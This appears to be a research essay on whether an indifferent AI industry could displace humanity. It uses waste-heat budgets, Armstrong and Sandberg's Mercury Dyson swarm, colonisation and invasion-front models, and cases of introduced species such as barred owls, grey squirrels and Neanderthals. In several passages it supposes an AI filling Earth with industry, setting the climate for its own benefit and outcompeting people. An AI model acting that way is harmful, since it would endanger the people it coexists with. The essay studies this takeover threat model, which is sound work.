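That is a limit for energy supply rather than a forecast for the economy. Binder says that chips and robots, which have long supply chains, could hold everything else back. The panels use a material that nobody yet makes at scale, and the battery depends on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run short at around 100 terawatts, about five times present energy use, although seawater contains much more iodine and other designs might not need caesium. Even so, the design shows that the cheapest way to grow quickly may be to cover land with disposable equipment, which would threaten the people who farm it.

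The main objection to these estimates is about automation. In 2023, Richards and colleagues doubted that machines would soon do all the mining, building and chip-making. In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder replies that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. He seems right about controlling robots, but his argument is less relevant to whether their hands would be capable enough, or how long it would take to build a billion robots. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum liked his work but thought it showed only that an industrial explosion was possible and gave very little indication of how likely it was.

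*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that efficiency gains lead people to use more energy overall, so tightening physical limits will prevent explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that physical limits are very unlikely to block such growth this century, because the economy is still so far from them. The heat table partly supports both papers. Explosive growth could begin on Earth, but it would then have to stop or move elsewhere. Waste heat wouldn't prevent an industry from doubling five or six times, which would transform the world. But if output and energy use both grew by 30% a year, waste heat would reach the 1% mark in 16 years and the 42 °C mark in 32.

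### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for expanding into space is in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg wanted to know how easily a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy it could reach. The six hours in the title is how long the Sun would take to emit enough energy for the launch. They proposed collecting that energy with a Dyson swarm built from Mercury.

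In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, robots begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mining machines, and launchers throw the rock into space. Factories there turn half of it into mirrors and other collectors, which beam power back to Mercury to launch more rock. They assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of that power goes into lifting rock, and that each load takes five years to become working collectors.

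At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre of panels receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight. On those assumptions, 0.3 gigawatts of that goes to launching rock. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so the first panels launch about 33 kilograms a second, or 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that rock is usable, which is enough for about 670 square kilometres of collectors at Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 3.9 kilograms per square metre.

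The project ends abruptly because the return on each cycle is so large. They calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. They say the details matter little as long as the feedback works, which is largely true. Starting with a thousandth of the panel area would add only about seven years. Doubling the five-year delay would matter more, stretching the project to roughly 60 years.

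thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, describes this kind of speculative engineering as "fun, but easy to criticize", and the plan does run into trouble over heat. Pulling Mercury apart takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If that is only a tenth of the energy used, and most of the rest turns to heat on the planet over four years, then Mercury's surface would have to reach about 13,000 °C to radiate it away. The Sun's surface is about 5,500 °C. If the machinery could tolerate 1,000 kelvin, the same job would take more than 100,000 years. Moving the processing into orbit and using launchers that waste only a tenth of their energy would cut this to something like 1,400 years, and dismantling many small asteroids would spread the heat over far more surface.

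Heat on Mercury would become a problem only near the end of the swarm's construction. About 15 years after the first panels started work, the swarm would have about 400,000 square kilometres of collectors and produce 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Mercury's heat would still be trivial then. A space industry could therefore relieve Earth long before anyone finished a Dyson swarm, provided that someone had already delivered a working, self-repairing factory to Mercury. Robert Freitas's 1980 design for a self-copying probe, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as very conservative, would take 500 years to make one copy.

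### Will the heat drive industry away in time?

These figures can be read as reassuring, because an AI that planned ahead would move its growth into space early. If its industry kept growing on Earth, heat, land and ores would all become problems within a dozen doublings. Balbi and Lingam describe three possible futures for a technological species whose energy use grows exponentially. It can keep growing until it makes its planet uninhabitable, stop growing, or move its energy use into space or onto lifeless worlds. An AI would presumably choose the last.

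On the other reading, the industry passes the levels that people can survive before it has good reason to leave. Balbi and Lingam leave open whether a species would reach space before it ruined its planet, but they have in mind a species that needs the planet and so would suffer from its own heat. Heat would impair machines only much later. Ten doublings of present energy use would warm Earth by 12 °C, and about 13 would bring the average surface temperature to the boiling point of water, counting the natural greenhouse effect. Between those points, Earth would be deadly to people over large areas but still usable for factories with good cooling.

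Timing does not clearly favour either reading. An AI industry that began at humanity's present energy use would reach the 1% mark in 4 to 13 years, using Binder's range of nine months to 2.2 years per doubling. Starting from the 55 gigawatts that data centres use now, it would need about 14 doublings, or 11 to 32 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would supply as much power after 15 years, not counting the time needed to set up a factory on Mercury.

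Moving to orbit also requires radiators that machines on Earth don't need. Starcloud estimates that these shed 633 watts per square metre (cited in World Economic Forum, 2026), so moving 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts of computing into orbit would take 1.9 million square kilometres of radiators, about the area of Mexico. An industry able to build panels on that scale could manage this, but it would be very unlikely to do so until staying on Earth had become expensive.

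Competition would make an early move to space less likely. If ten equal AIs shared the planet, each would suffer only a tenth of the harm its own heat did to machines, so all ten would have a reason to keep building. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* describes Binder's similar argument that competition makes restraint unstable. In his example, two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. A government that held its industry back to protect the climate would risk falling behind in the same way.

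An AI could also stay on Earth and cool the planet. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air and sunshades in space. Extra heat of 8.6% would cause 6 °C of warming, and cancelling it would mean blocking about the same share of sunlight. Farmers might cope with the dimmer light. But an indifferent AI would set the temperature for its own benefit, and it might find a warmer or much colder Earth more useful.

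An indifferent AI seems more likely to fill the Earth before moving to space, mainly because the damage to people comes earlier than the damage to machines. It could still move to space first if a large space industry existed before robots took over much of the work on Earth, or if governments could make heat and land expensive enough while they still controlled the industry.

### Can the weaker competitor survive by moving faster?

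Some weak competitors, including many weeds, survive by reaching empty ground quickly. When a fire or a fallen tree opens a gap, the weed seeds it before anything else arrives, and by the time a stronger plant takes over, the weed's seeds have spread elsewhere. Alan Hastings in 1980 and Tilman in 1994 worked out how quick such a species has to be to survive.

Imagine a large number of sites, each with room for one species. Let p₁ be the share of sites that the stronger competitor holds and p₂ the share that the weaker one holds. Each species colonises new sites at a rate c₁ or c₂, and each loses sites to accidents at the same rate m. The stronger competitor can take any site it does not already hold, including one belonging to the weaker, so it behaves as if the weaker did not exist:

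dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − p₁) − mp₁.

It stops spreading when p₁ = 1 − m/c₁, which leaves a share m/c₁ of sites empty. The weaker one can colonise only those empty sites, and it loses sites both to accidents and to the stronger:

dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − p₂) − mp₂ − c₁p₁p₂.

When the weaker competitor is rare, its growth rate per occupied site is c₂ × m/c₁ − m − c₁(1 − m/c₁), which simplifies to c₂m/c₁ − c₁. It can recover from rarity only if this is positive, or in other words if

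c₂ > c₁²/m.

Suppose accidents clear a tenth of the sites each year. If the stronger competitor colonises at a rate of 0.2, it fills half the sites, and the weaker one must colonise at more than 0.4, twice the stronger one's rate, to survive. If the stronger competitor colonises at 0.5, it fills 80% of the sites, and the weaker one must exceed 2.5, five times the stronger one's rate. The weaker competitor therefore needs a larger relative advantage in colonising when the stronger one spreads faster.

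This would help people only if they colonised space faster than AI, but machines can settle space far more easily. To persist alongside an AI, people would need a colonisation rate above c₁²/m, where c₁ is the AI's colonisation rate and m is the rate at which settlements die out. The AI itself can persist only if c₁ is larger than m, which makes c₁²/m larger than c₁. Anyone slower than the AI therefore falls short of the required rate, whatever the exact values.

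The result assumes that both sides lose sites equally often. If accidents or sabotage cleared 18% of the machines' sites a year but only 1% of people's, and machines colonised at a rate of 0.2, people could recover with a colonisation rate of just over 0.033, a sixth of the machines' rate. But this would require something to keep destroying machines without harming people nearby.

In nature, the trade-off holds because a plant that puts more energy into seeds has less for roots and leaves. In *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* (2018), Catford, Bode and Tilman studied what happens when an introduced species escapes this trade-off. People may plant the species year after year, giving it seed that its own population did not have to produce. It may also have left its diseases and predators behind. European plants that have spread in the United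 States carry on average 84% fewer kinds of fungus there than at home.

Catford and colleagues simulated communities of 20 species that could all coexist because the weaker competitors spread faster. They then gave the tenth-strongest species a steady supply of seed from outside. A small supply eliminated three of the ten weaker species, doubling it eliminated five, and doubling it again eliminated seven. Lowering the favoured species' death rate also caused extinctions. These are model results, and Catford and colleagues stress that most introduced species never come to dominate their new habitats.

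In the two-species equations, colonists from outside make it harder for the weaker competitor to survive. If both species have a loss rate of 0.05 and the stronger has a colonisation rate of 0.1, the weaker needs a colonisation rate above 0.2. If the stronger also receives outside colonists at a rate of 0.05, it fills 71% of the sites instead of 50%, and the weaker needs a rate above 0.58. Halving the stronger competitor's losses instead would raise the requirement to 0.5. An AI industry could have both advantages, with factories on one world supplying machines to another and repair crews keeping losses low.

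The extinctions in these simulations took a long time, with the favoured species gradually increasing as the others dwindled. Ecologists use the term "extinction debt" for such losses when past changes have made them inevitable but they are not yet complete.

Catford and colleagues also tested a temporary supply of seed. Most native populations might eventually recover after the supply stopped, but they stayed scarce for many generations, during which a drought or bad luck could wipe them out. People would be in roughly this position if an AI industry filled much of Earth and then moved to space. They could recover only if the industry also left behind a climate and soil they could use, and the model doesn't include ruined sites.

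### The speed of a moving front

Ecologists can also estimate how fast a population advances across open country. If its members wander at random and multiply wherever there is room, the edge of its range moves at

v = 2√(rD),

where r is the growth rate when the population is sparse and D measures how quickly its members spread out. From a single starting point, wandering thins the population at distance x by a factor of roughly e^(−x²/4Dt), while growth multiplies it by e^(rt). The edge lies where the two cancel, at x²/4Dt = rt, which gives x = 2√(rD) × t.

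The grey squirrel's spread through Britain is a standard test of the formula. In 1989, Akira Okubo and colleagues used a growth rate of 0.82 a year and a D of about 18 square kilometres a year. The formula then gives a speed of 7.7 kilometres a year, very close to what naturalists had recorded. The match is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because D is hard to measure when a few squirrels travel much farther than the rest.

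Speed depends on the square root of the growth rate, r, so a large advantage in growth gives a smaller one in speed. An industry that doubles every year has an r of 0.69, about 23 times the 0.03 of a fast-growing human population. If both moved around equally well, the machines' front would advance nearly five times as fast as the people's.

The formula probably greatly underestimates how fast machines would spread, since they have no need to wander. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly straight to distant targets instead of hopping from one star to the next, and in ecology even a few long jumps can make an invasion speed up. Even by the formula's low estimate, if people began settling outwards a hundred years before the machines, at a fifth of the machines' speed, the machines would overtake them 25 years after setting out.

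## How often do introduced species eliminate native competitors?

People have carried thousands of species to places they could not have reached alone. These introductions are unplanned trials of how newcomers affect resident species. More than 37,000 introduced species now live wild outside their original range, and about 3,500 of them have documented harmful effects, according to *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*. Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) wrote it for IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews biodiversity research.

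Introduced species have contributed to more than half of the extinctions with known causes. They have rarely caused an extinction through competition alone, although they often eliminate native competitors from large areas.

### The extinction figures

Roy and colleagues conclude that introduced species contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions of animals and plants and were the only known cause of 16%. Of the extinctions in which introduced species were a major cause, 90% were on islands. In 2016, Céline Bellard, Phillip Cassey and Tim Blackburn analysed plants, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals that had died out since 1500. Introduced species were the second most common cause of extinction overall and the most common for vertebrates.

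Other counts give much lower figures. In *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?*, Gurevitch and Padilla (2004) put the share below 2%, using the Red List, the conservation organisation IUCN's database of threatened and extinct species. Clavero and García-Berthou replied in *Invasive species are a leading cause of animal extinctions* that the database field behind this figure was blank for almost every extinct species, including all 129 birds. They read each entry and found causes for 170 extinct animal species. Introduced species contributed to 91 of those extinctions and were the only cause mentioned in 34.

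*Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* uses a more recent count from the same database, linking introduced species to the extinction of 261 animal species and 39 plant species. Excluding extinctions with no listed cause removes most of the disagreement.

| Count | Extinctions linked to introduced species | Share of all extinctions counted | Share of those with a listed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
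| Gurevitch and Padilla | 10 | 1% of 762 | 26% of 39 |
| Clavero and García-Berthou (animals only) | 91 | 13% of 680 | 54% of 170 |
| *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* | 300 | 32% of 935 | 63% of 474 |

The last column assumes that the unexplained extinctions had roughly the same causes as the explained ones, which nobody can check. Even so, "below 2%" was far too low.

### Why predators and diseases dominate

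These totals include both predators, such as rats that eat eggs, and competitors, such as weeds that shade seedlings. Roy and colleagues find that introduced species harm native ones through competition in 24% of documented cases and through predation in 18%. Although competition is more common, it seldom drives a native species extinct.

Bird extinctions are the best recorded. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* (Szabo, Khwaja and colleagues, 2012) lists 279 species and subspecies of bird that have probably died out since 1500. Introduced species contributed to 152 of these losses, through predation in 117 cases, habitat damage in 31, disease in 29 and competition in only 6, with some birds counted under more than one cause.

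The ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines found a similar pattern among vertebrates generally, with predators causing four-fifths of the extinctions linked to introduced species (The New York Times, 2008). Sax explained that "if you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives". A competitor has to find and use the shared resource better than the native does, which it may fail to do on poor soil or in a cold valley.

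Predators also act faster than competitors. A cat can kill a breeding adult in seconds, whereas a plant that shades out seedlings may leave the adult trees standing for centuries. A predator with other prey, like the Santa Cruz eagles, does not go hungry when one prey species becomes rare. A disease can persist in the same way if another species carries it. Hawaii's native birds die of avian malaria, while many introduced birds survive it and keep infecting the mosquitoes that spread it.

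IPBES's *Messages from the summary for policymakers* supports this ranking for local losses too. Vertebrates make up about 13% of harmful introduced species but 51% of those known to have eliminated a native species from some area. For plants, the figures are 30% and 15%.

This offers little reassurance if AI would compete with people rather than hunt them. Competition often stops short of eliminating a species because its reach is limited, but waste heat has no such limit. An industry that made the whole planet too hot for crops would harm people everywhere they live, as Sax's predators harm their prey.

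### The case that competition rarely finishes the job

Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, concluded from theory and field data that competition from introduced species is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction, either globally or in most local communities. He considered habitat loss and species that eat or infect others more likely causes.

Gurevitch and Padilla added that an introduced species may be the main cause of a native species' decline or may only accompany it. Introduced plants often spread where people have cleared forest or let livestock loose, so native plants may be declining for the same reason that the introduced ones are thriving. They re-examined 602 threatened American plants that introduced species were said to affect. Only 4% faced introduced plants without also facing livestock, other introduced herbivores or direct damage to their habitat. Nearly 40% were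 Hawaiian plants threatened by a combination of pigs, goats and introduced plants.

The islands of New Zealand had about 2,065 native plant species when Sax and Gaines published their analysis in 2008. By then, 2,069 introduced species had established themselves in the wild, roughly doubling the country's number of plant species. Only three native species had died out.

Other islands resemble New Zealand. *Drivers of the relative richness of naturalized and invasive plant species* finds that 82 islands, about a quarter of those it covers, have more established introduced plant species than native ones. If strong competition normally led to quick extinction, these islands should have lost far more native species.

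Ricciardi (2004), in *Assessing species invasions as a cause of extinction*, objected that global extinction is too coarse a measure, because a species can lose most of its populations without dying out. His example was North America's native freshwater mussels. Pollution and dams had been reducing them for over a century before the zebra mussel arrived in the 1980s, so Gurevitch and Padilla considered its role in their decline unclear. But zebra mussels attach to native mussels and interfere with their feeding, and Ricciardi reported that dense colonies had made local extinction ten times faster. Native mussels survived better when researchers cleaned the zebra mussels off. No species had died out worldwide, but whole populations in the St Lawrence River had disappeared within a few years.

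Both sides can be right, because competition from introduced species has so far caused many local losses but few global extinctions. The distinction between local and global loss would matter less to people facing an AI industry than it does in a list of extinct species. If a few million people survived in the Arctic, that would count as persistence, but hardly anyone who says that AI will leave Earth alone means that.

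### Extinctions that have not happened yet

New Zealand's low losses may also reflect how recently most of its introduced plants arrived. Some native species may already be bound to disappear over the coming centuries, a delayed loss that David Tilman, Robert May and colleagues named "extinction debt" in 1994.

Tilman and colleagues used the same model of competitors colonising sites that sets the speed requirement for weedy species, and asked what happens when people permanently destroy a share D of the sites. For the strongest competitor, the equation becomes

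dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − D − p₁) − mp₁.

As before, c₁ and m are its colonisation and loss rates. It held a share 1 − m/c₁ of the sites before the destruction, and it can persist afterwards only if D is smaller than that share, because otherwise too few sites remain for it to colonise.

Suppose c₁ is 0.125 a year and m is 0.1, so the species holds 20% of the sites. If people destroy a quarter of all sites at random, the species will eventually die out, even though three-quarters of the habitat remains and it still occupies 15% of the original sites. It would hold about 3% after a century and about 0.2% after 500 years, so surveys during most of that time would still find it.

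This model is about destroyed habitat, but competition can be just as slow. In the earlier example where population 2's carrying capacity rises to 250, population 1, once rare, shrinks at a quarter of its maximum growth rate. If people were population 1 and could grow in number by at most 3% a year, they would shrink by 0.75% a year, halving every 92 years. At that rate, eight billion people would take about 3,000 years to die out.

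Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, suggest tracking how far a native plant has moved towards extinction instead of waiting for the end. They describe six thresholds:

1. Deaths and departures exceed births and arrivals, so the population declines.
2. No living plants remain in at least one place, though seeds survive in the soil.
3. At least one population has gone completely, including its seeds.
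4. No living plants remain anywhere in the wild, but some buried seeds do.
5. The species has gone from the wild and survives, if at all, only in collections.
6. Every plant and seed has gone.

They know of no plant that has crossed the last threshold entirely because of introduced plants, but they find abundant evidence of plants crossing the first two thresholds and some evidence of plants crossing the third. At a New Zealand site, researchers could no longer find 24% of the native plant species after an introduced vine, *Clematis vitalba*, had been spreading for 26 years. The missing species included 37% of the herbs but none of the tall trees, as one would expect if long-lived plants take longer to disappear.

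Downey and Richardson argue that competition can eliminate a native species only if the pressure covers its whole range for long enough. One introduced plant species is unlikely to exert that much pressure on a widespread native, but several together might, each competing with it in a different part of its range.

Native species can die out even in places their competitors don't take over, if those competitors occupy the land in between. Benjamin Gilbert and Jonathan Levine studied Californian grassland in 2013, where European grasses had confined native plants to patches of poor soil. As the patches became smaller, more of the native populations died out by chance, and the grass between the patches stopped seeds from travelling to refill the empty ones. Gilbert and Levine calculated that extinction could follow after hundreds of years.

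*Strong indication of an extinction‐based saturation of the flora* compared vegetation samples from 1917 and 2011 on Alejandro Selkirk Island, off Chile. The total number of species had barely changed, but plants found nowhere else had declined and introduced ones had increased. The number of species can therefore stay stable while introduced plants are replacing native ones. Goats and a changing climate probably contributed, so the change can't be attributed to competition alone.

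Extinction debt is hard to disprove, because whenever a native species survives, one can say that it has not had time to die out. Hardin admitted a similar weakness in his principle. The argument is convincing only with separate evidence of decline, such as falling numbers, failed breeding or shrinking seed banks. Where native populations are steady and can still recover from losses, the introduced species is probably not eliminating them.

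### Barred owls and spotted owls

The northern spotted owl lives in old forests from British Columbia to northern California. Loggers cut down much of its habitat in the 20th century, and in 1994 the US government protected a large part of what remained on federal land. The owls kept declining. By then the barred owl, a slightly larger relative from eastern North America, had spread into their forests. Nobody released it there, but the trees that settlers planted on the Great Plains may have helped it cross them.

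David Wiens and colleagues found in 2014 that the diets of barred and spotted owls in western Oregon overlapped by 42%. Barred owls also eat crayfish, snails and other small prey that spotted owls seldom take, and their home ranges were about a third the size of spotted owls'. Eating these other prey lets more barred owls live in each square kilometre of forest, where they also eat flying squirrels and drive spotted owls off their territories. The extra food has the same effect as raising K₂ in the competition equations.

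Wiens and colleagues tested the effect of competition in an experiment published in 2021. In five areas in Washington, Oregon and California, they removed nearly 2,500 barred owls, mostly by shooting them. They removed the owls from only part of each area and left barred owls in the rest alone. They then compared how spotted owls fared in both parts before and after the removals.

Spotted owl numbers fell by 12.1% a year where barred owls stayed, a rate that would halve a population in just over five years. Where the teams removed barred owls, the decline slowed to 0.2% a year. Most of the improvement came from better survival, and the rest came from new birds settling in. Logging, weather and old age affected both parts of each area, so they cannot easily explain the difference, and the result is about as strong as field evidence of competition gets.

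Plenty of old forest remained, but barred owls could use it too, so it did not save the spotted owls. When researchers removed 76 barred owls in California's Sierra Nevada, spotted owls of another subspecies returned to more than half of the vacated territories within a year, which showed that the habitat was still suitable.

Barred owls also had the eastern half of the continent, where no spotted owls live. They spread into the western forests anyway, and barred owls from elsewhere now replace those that people shoot. In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years. The northern spotted owl is not extinct, but it seems unlikely to last in much of its range without such culling.

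### Grey squirrels and red squirrels

Landowners released American grey squirrels in Britain from 1876 onwards. In 2018 the Mammal Society estimated that Britain had 2.7 million greys and 287,000 native red squirrels, with most of the reds in Scotland. A virus was responsible for much of the greys' advance, so competition alone doesn't explain it, even though Okubo's formula closely matched its speed.

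Grey squirrels carry squirrelpox and usually show no symptoms, while most red squirrels that catch it die within a few weeks. Steven Rushton and colleagues estimated in 2006 that reds disappeared 17 to 25 times faster where greys carried the virus than where they did not. Daniel Tompkins and colleagues had already found that a model of Norfolk's squirrels could reproduce the reds' historical decline only if it included the disease.

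Grey squirrels spread in Italy from a release near Turin in 1948, and red squirrels disappeared from the woods the greys occupied, even though researchers found no squirrelpox there. The greys dug up seeds that the reds had buried for the winter. Female reds then weighed less in spring and bred less, and fewer young reds found places to settle. So competition was enough to replace the reds locally, and squirrelpox, where it occurs, mainly makes the replacement faster.

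Grey squirrels displace red squirrels partly because they thrive on acorns, which reds digest poorly. In 1993, Kenward and Holm modelled woods where both species ate hazelnuts in autumn, but greys then lived on acorns through the winter. They predicted that reds were unlikely to survive alongside greys if oaks made up more than 14% of the canopy.

In the model, acorns supported more grey squirrels, which ate the hazelnuts as well, so the extra food did not relieve the competition with red squirrels. Of these cases, this is the closest parallel to an AI industry with its own energy supply.

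Some red squirrels have survived in habitat that suits grey squirrels poorly. Spruce forests such as Kielder in northern England produce small seeds that support few squirrels of either species, but reds manage better on them. Reds have also recovered on islands such as Anglesey, off Wales, where their numbers rose from about 40 to several hundred after people removed the greys.

The refuges give less protection against disease. Squirrelpox killed more than 80% of the red squirrels in the pine woods at Formby, near Liverpool, in an outbreak that peaked in 2008, though the population later partly recovered. Red squirrels live across Europe and northern Asia, so the species would survive even if it disappeared from Britain.

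### Argentine ants

The Argentine ant reached California in the early 1900s and now occupies much of its coast. It finds food quickly, fights for it and raids the nests of native ants. Workers from different nests usually tolerate one another over huge areas, whereas many native ants fight neighbours of their own species. In the competition equations, this means Argentine ants limit their own growth unusually little. In 1998, David Holway, Andrew Suarez and Ted Case found in the laboratory that colonies grew larger when neighbouring nests did not fight.

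Where Argentine ants become abundant, most native ants that live above ground disappear. A few species persist because they differ enough from the invader. The winter ant, *Prenolepis imparis*, forages in cold weather, when Argentine ants are sluggish, and also sprays them with a toxic secretion.

Dry ground is the main refuge for native ants, because Argentine ants dry out easily and, in southern California, do best near streams, gardens and watered lawns. Suarez, Douglas Bolger and Case surveyed 40 fragments of scrub among the suburbs of San Diego. Fragments with areas free of Argentine ants had kept more native species than those without, so in this case habitat the Argentine ants left unused protected the weaker competitors.

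Irrigation moved the boundary of that refuge in an experiment that Sean Menke and Holway published in 2006. When they ran drip irrigation into dry scrub, Argentine ants moved in and became more abundant, and they withdrew when the water stopped. The native ants had depended on a shortage that someone else could end with little effort. People behind Bardi's border of cloudy land would depend on the same kind of shortage.

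Argentine ants have severe effects on native ants, but these effects are local and sometimes temporary. When Meghan Cooling and colleagues revisited 150 sites in New Zealand where Argentine ants had lived, the species had vanished from about 40% of them without any obvious cause, and other ants had begun to recover. Biologists have not attributed the global extinction of any native ant to Argentine ants.

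### How far the record applies

Some native species survive because people intervene, for example by shooting barred owls and trapping grey squirrels. Roy and colleagues report that 88% of attempts over the past century to remove introduced species on 998 islands succeeded. Extinction counts therefore understate how many native species would have been eliminated if people had not intervened. People competing with a superintelligence would have to protect themselves, because nobody more powerful would be there to intervene for them.

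Survivorship bias also makes the figures understate losses. Botanists can only study the natives that remain, and Downey and Richardson point out that the most sensitive species may already have disappeared. On many Pacific islands, the birds that Europeans described had survived centuries of human settlement that wiped out other species. But research also concentrates on the worst invaders, which makes introduced species look more harmful than they usually are.

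The extinction record is also skewed toward islands. Szabo and colleagues found that 79% of extinct bird species had lived on oceanic islands, and many of these species had small ranges and no experience of predatory mammals. In a 2025 analysis of 912 extinctions, Kristen Saban and John Wiens found that introduced species had caused extinctions mostly on islands, and warned against projecting that pattern onto continents, where habitat loss is the greater threat. Humans resemble a continental species in that they live almost everywhere and adapt quickly, but like an island species they have nowhere else to go.

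Most introduced species never become dominant. Among established introduced species, 6% of plants, 14% of vertebrates and 22% of invertebrates have documented harmful effects, according to Roy and colleagues. *Drivers of the relative richness of naturalized and invasive plant species* reports that islands have a median of 48 established introduced plant species for every 100 native ones, but only 2.4 invasive ones.

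A superintelligence would not be a typical newcomer, so those odds are not reassuring, and the barred owl is a better guide than the average garden plant. It is also hard to tell early on which newcomers will spread, because some introduced species stay scarce for decades and then multiply after a competitor disappears or something starts carrying their seeds.

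## What do past replacements of mammals and early humans show?

In his 1998 book *Robot*, Hans Moravec wrote, "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." His example was South America, which was an island for tens of millions of years. He described its mammals as marsupials, including pouched counterparts of rats, deer and tigers. When the Isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals walked in from the north. Moravec wrote that they eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years because the placentals' metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems worked slightly better. He argued that superior robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market.

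Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the passage a much larger audience when he quoted it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for Wired. Moravec argued that competing robot industries would push the prices of matter, energy and space beyond what people can pay. He expected governments to delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots. His argument about prices could be right even if he was wrong about the marsupials, but they were his evidence that superior competitors nearly always win and do so quickly.

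### What happened in South America

Many of the animals in Moravec's example were placentals, not marsupials. They included South America's sloths, armadillos and native hoofed mammals, as well as its monkeys and rodents, whose ancestors had come from Africa. The large native predators were sparassodonts, a group of extinct marsupial relatives that included fox-like and sabre-toothed hunters.

The encounter between North and South American mammals also took millions of years. Ground sloths reached North America about 9 million years ago and relatives of the raccoon reached South America about 7.3 million years ago, according to *In the Wake of Invasion*, a study of South American rodents. The land bridge was not complete until around 3 million years ago. *The Great American Biotic Interchange revisited* explains that animals still crossed in pulses after that because the connection depended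 on sea level and climate.

Moravec was right that the outcome was lopsided. More than half of South America's mammal genera now descend from northern immigrants, while only 10% of North America's have southern ancestors. In 2020, the palaeobiologist Juan Carrillo and colleagues used about 20,000 fossil records to test four possible explanations: northern mammals moved more readily, they diversified more after they arrived, they had more species available to move, or southern mammals died out more often.

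In *QnAs with Juan Carrillo* (Azar, 2020), Carrillo explains that the evidence favoured extinction in the south. Native South American mammals suffered heavy losses during the Pliocene, about 5.3 to 2.6 million years ago, so fewer remained to go north when movement increased. Carrillo suspects a mix of causes, including a cooler and drier climate, new predators, and diseases that the immigrants carried. Most of the fossils come from southern South America, so the tropics may have been different. He thinks it oversimplifies matters to call the southern mammals less competitive.

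South America's native predators, the sparassodonts, fit Moravec's account especially badly. In *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)*, Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022) estimated how often sparassodont species formed and died out. Extinctions began to outnumber new species about 17 million years ago, long before placental carnivores arrived, and the last sparassodonts disappeared about 3 million years ago. The rates were linked to the variety of prey, the climate and the rising Andes, but not to the number of other predator species.

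*No evidence for niche competition* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) compared the climates in which three sabre-toothed predators lived. The climate range of the native *Thylacosmilus* overlapped little with that of one northern species of *Smilodon* (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1) and more with that of another (0.34). But the second species probably never met *Thylacosmilus*, because nobody has found its fossils in Argentina, the only country with known *Thylacosmilus* fossils. The main comparison used only 28 fossils, so it can't rule out competition.

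Some native herbivores lasted far longer. *Toxodon* and *Macrauchenia*, two large hoofed mammals, lived alongside northern horses and deer for about two million years. They died out between 12,900 and 11,700 years ago, and researchers still disagree about whether people, climate or both killed them off, according to *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models*. Armadillos and opossums are still common, and one opossum species has spread as far north as Canada.

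Competition may still explain why no new native predators evolved after the sparassodonts had gone, since northern cats and dogs had taken over their role as predators. A newcomer can benefit from a loss it did not cause and then prevent a recovery, which is a different danger from the one Moravec described. If an epidemic emptied much of the Earth of people, machines could occupy the land and keep the human population from recovering.

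### How a few modern humans could displace many Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a closer comparison for people because both groups were intelligent, made tools and depended on much the same food. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. Modern humans reached north-western Europe around 47,000 years ago. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (2008), Banks, d'Errico and colleagues combined data from archaeological sites with simulations of the ancient climate and concluded that the two groups used similar niches.

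Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, asked how a small group of newcomers could displace a larger resident population if both were equally intelligent. They began with the Lotka–Volterra equations and made each population's carrying capacity depend on its culture level, z, which stands for something like its number of useful skills and tools. Culture changes according to

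dz/dt = δN − γz,

where N is the size of the population, δ is the rate at which each member adds innovations and γ is the rate at which the population loses them. A larger population can maintain more culture, and more culture lets the land support a larger population. A population on its own can therefore settle into either of two stable states, small with a simple culture or large with an advanced one.

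In an example with invented numbers, a small band of modern humans with an advanced culture enters a region with 100 Neanderthals, who have a simple culture. The carrying capacity is 100 for a population with a simple culture and 300 for one with an advanced culture. A population needs 200 members to keep an advanced culture permanently, and both competition coefficients are 0.5.

The Neanderthals take up only 50 of the newcomers' 300 places, so the newcomers multiply. If they pass 200 before their skills fade, they grow towards 300, enough to take up 150 of the Neanderthals' places. The Neanderthals have only 100, so they die out. If the skills fade first, the newcomers' carrying capacity falls to 100 and both populations settle at about 67. This is why Gilpin and colleagues found that exclusion was more likely when populations grew faster than cultures changed.

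Like the private resource in the earlier examples, culture in this model raises one competitor's carrying capacity without changing how much the two competitors overlap. An AI industry could benefit from a similar feedback if more machines did more research and that research allowed still more machines.

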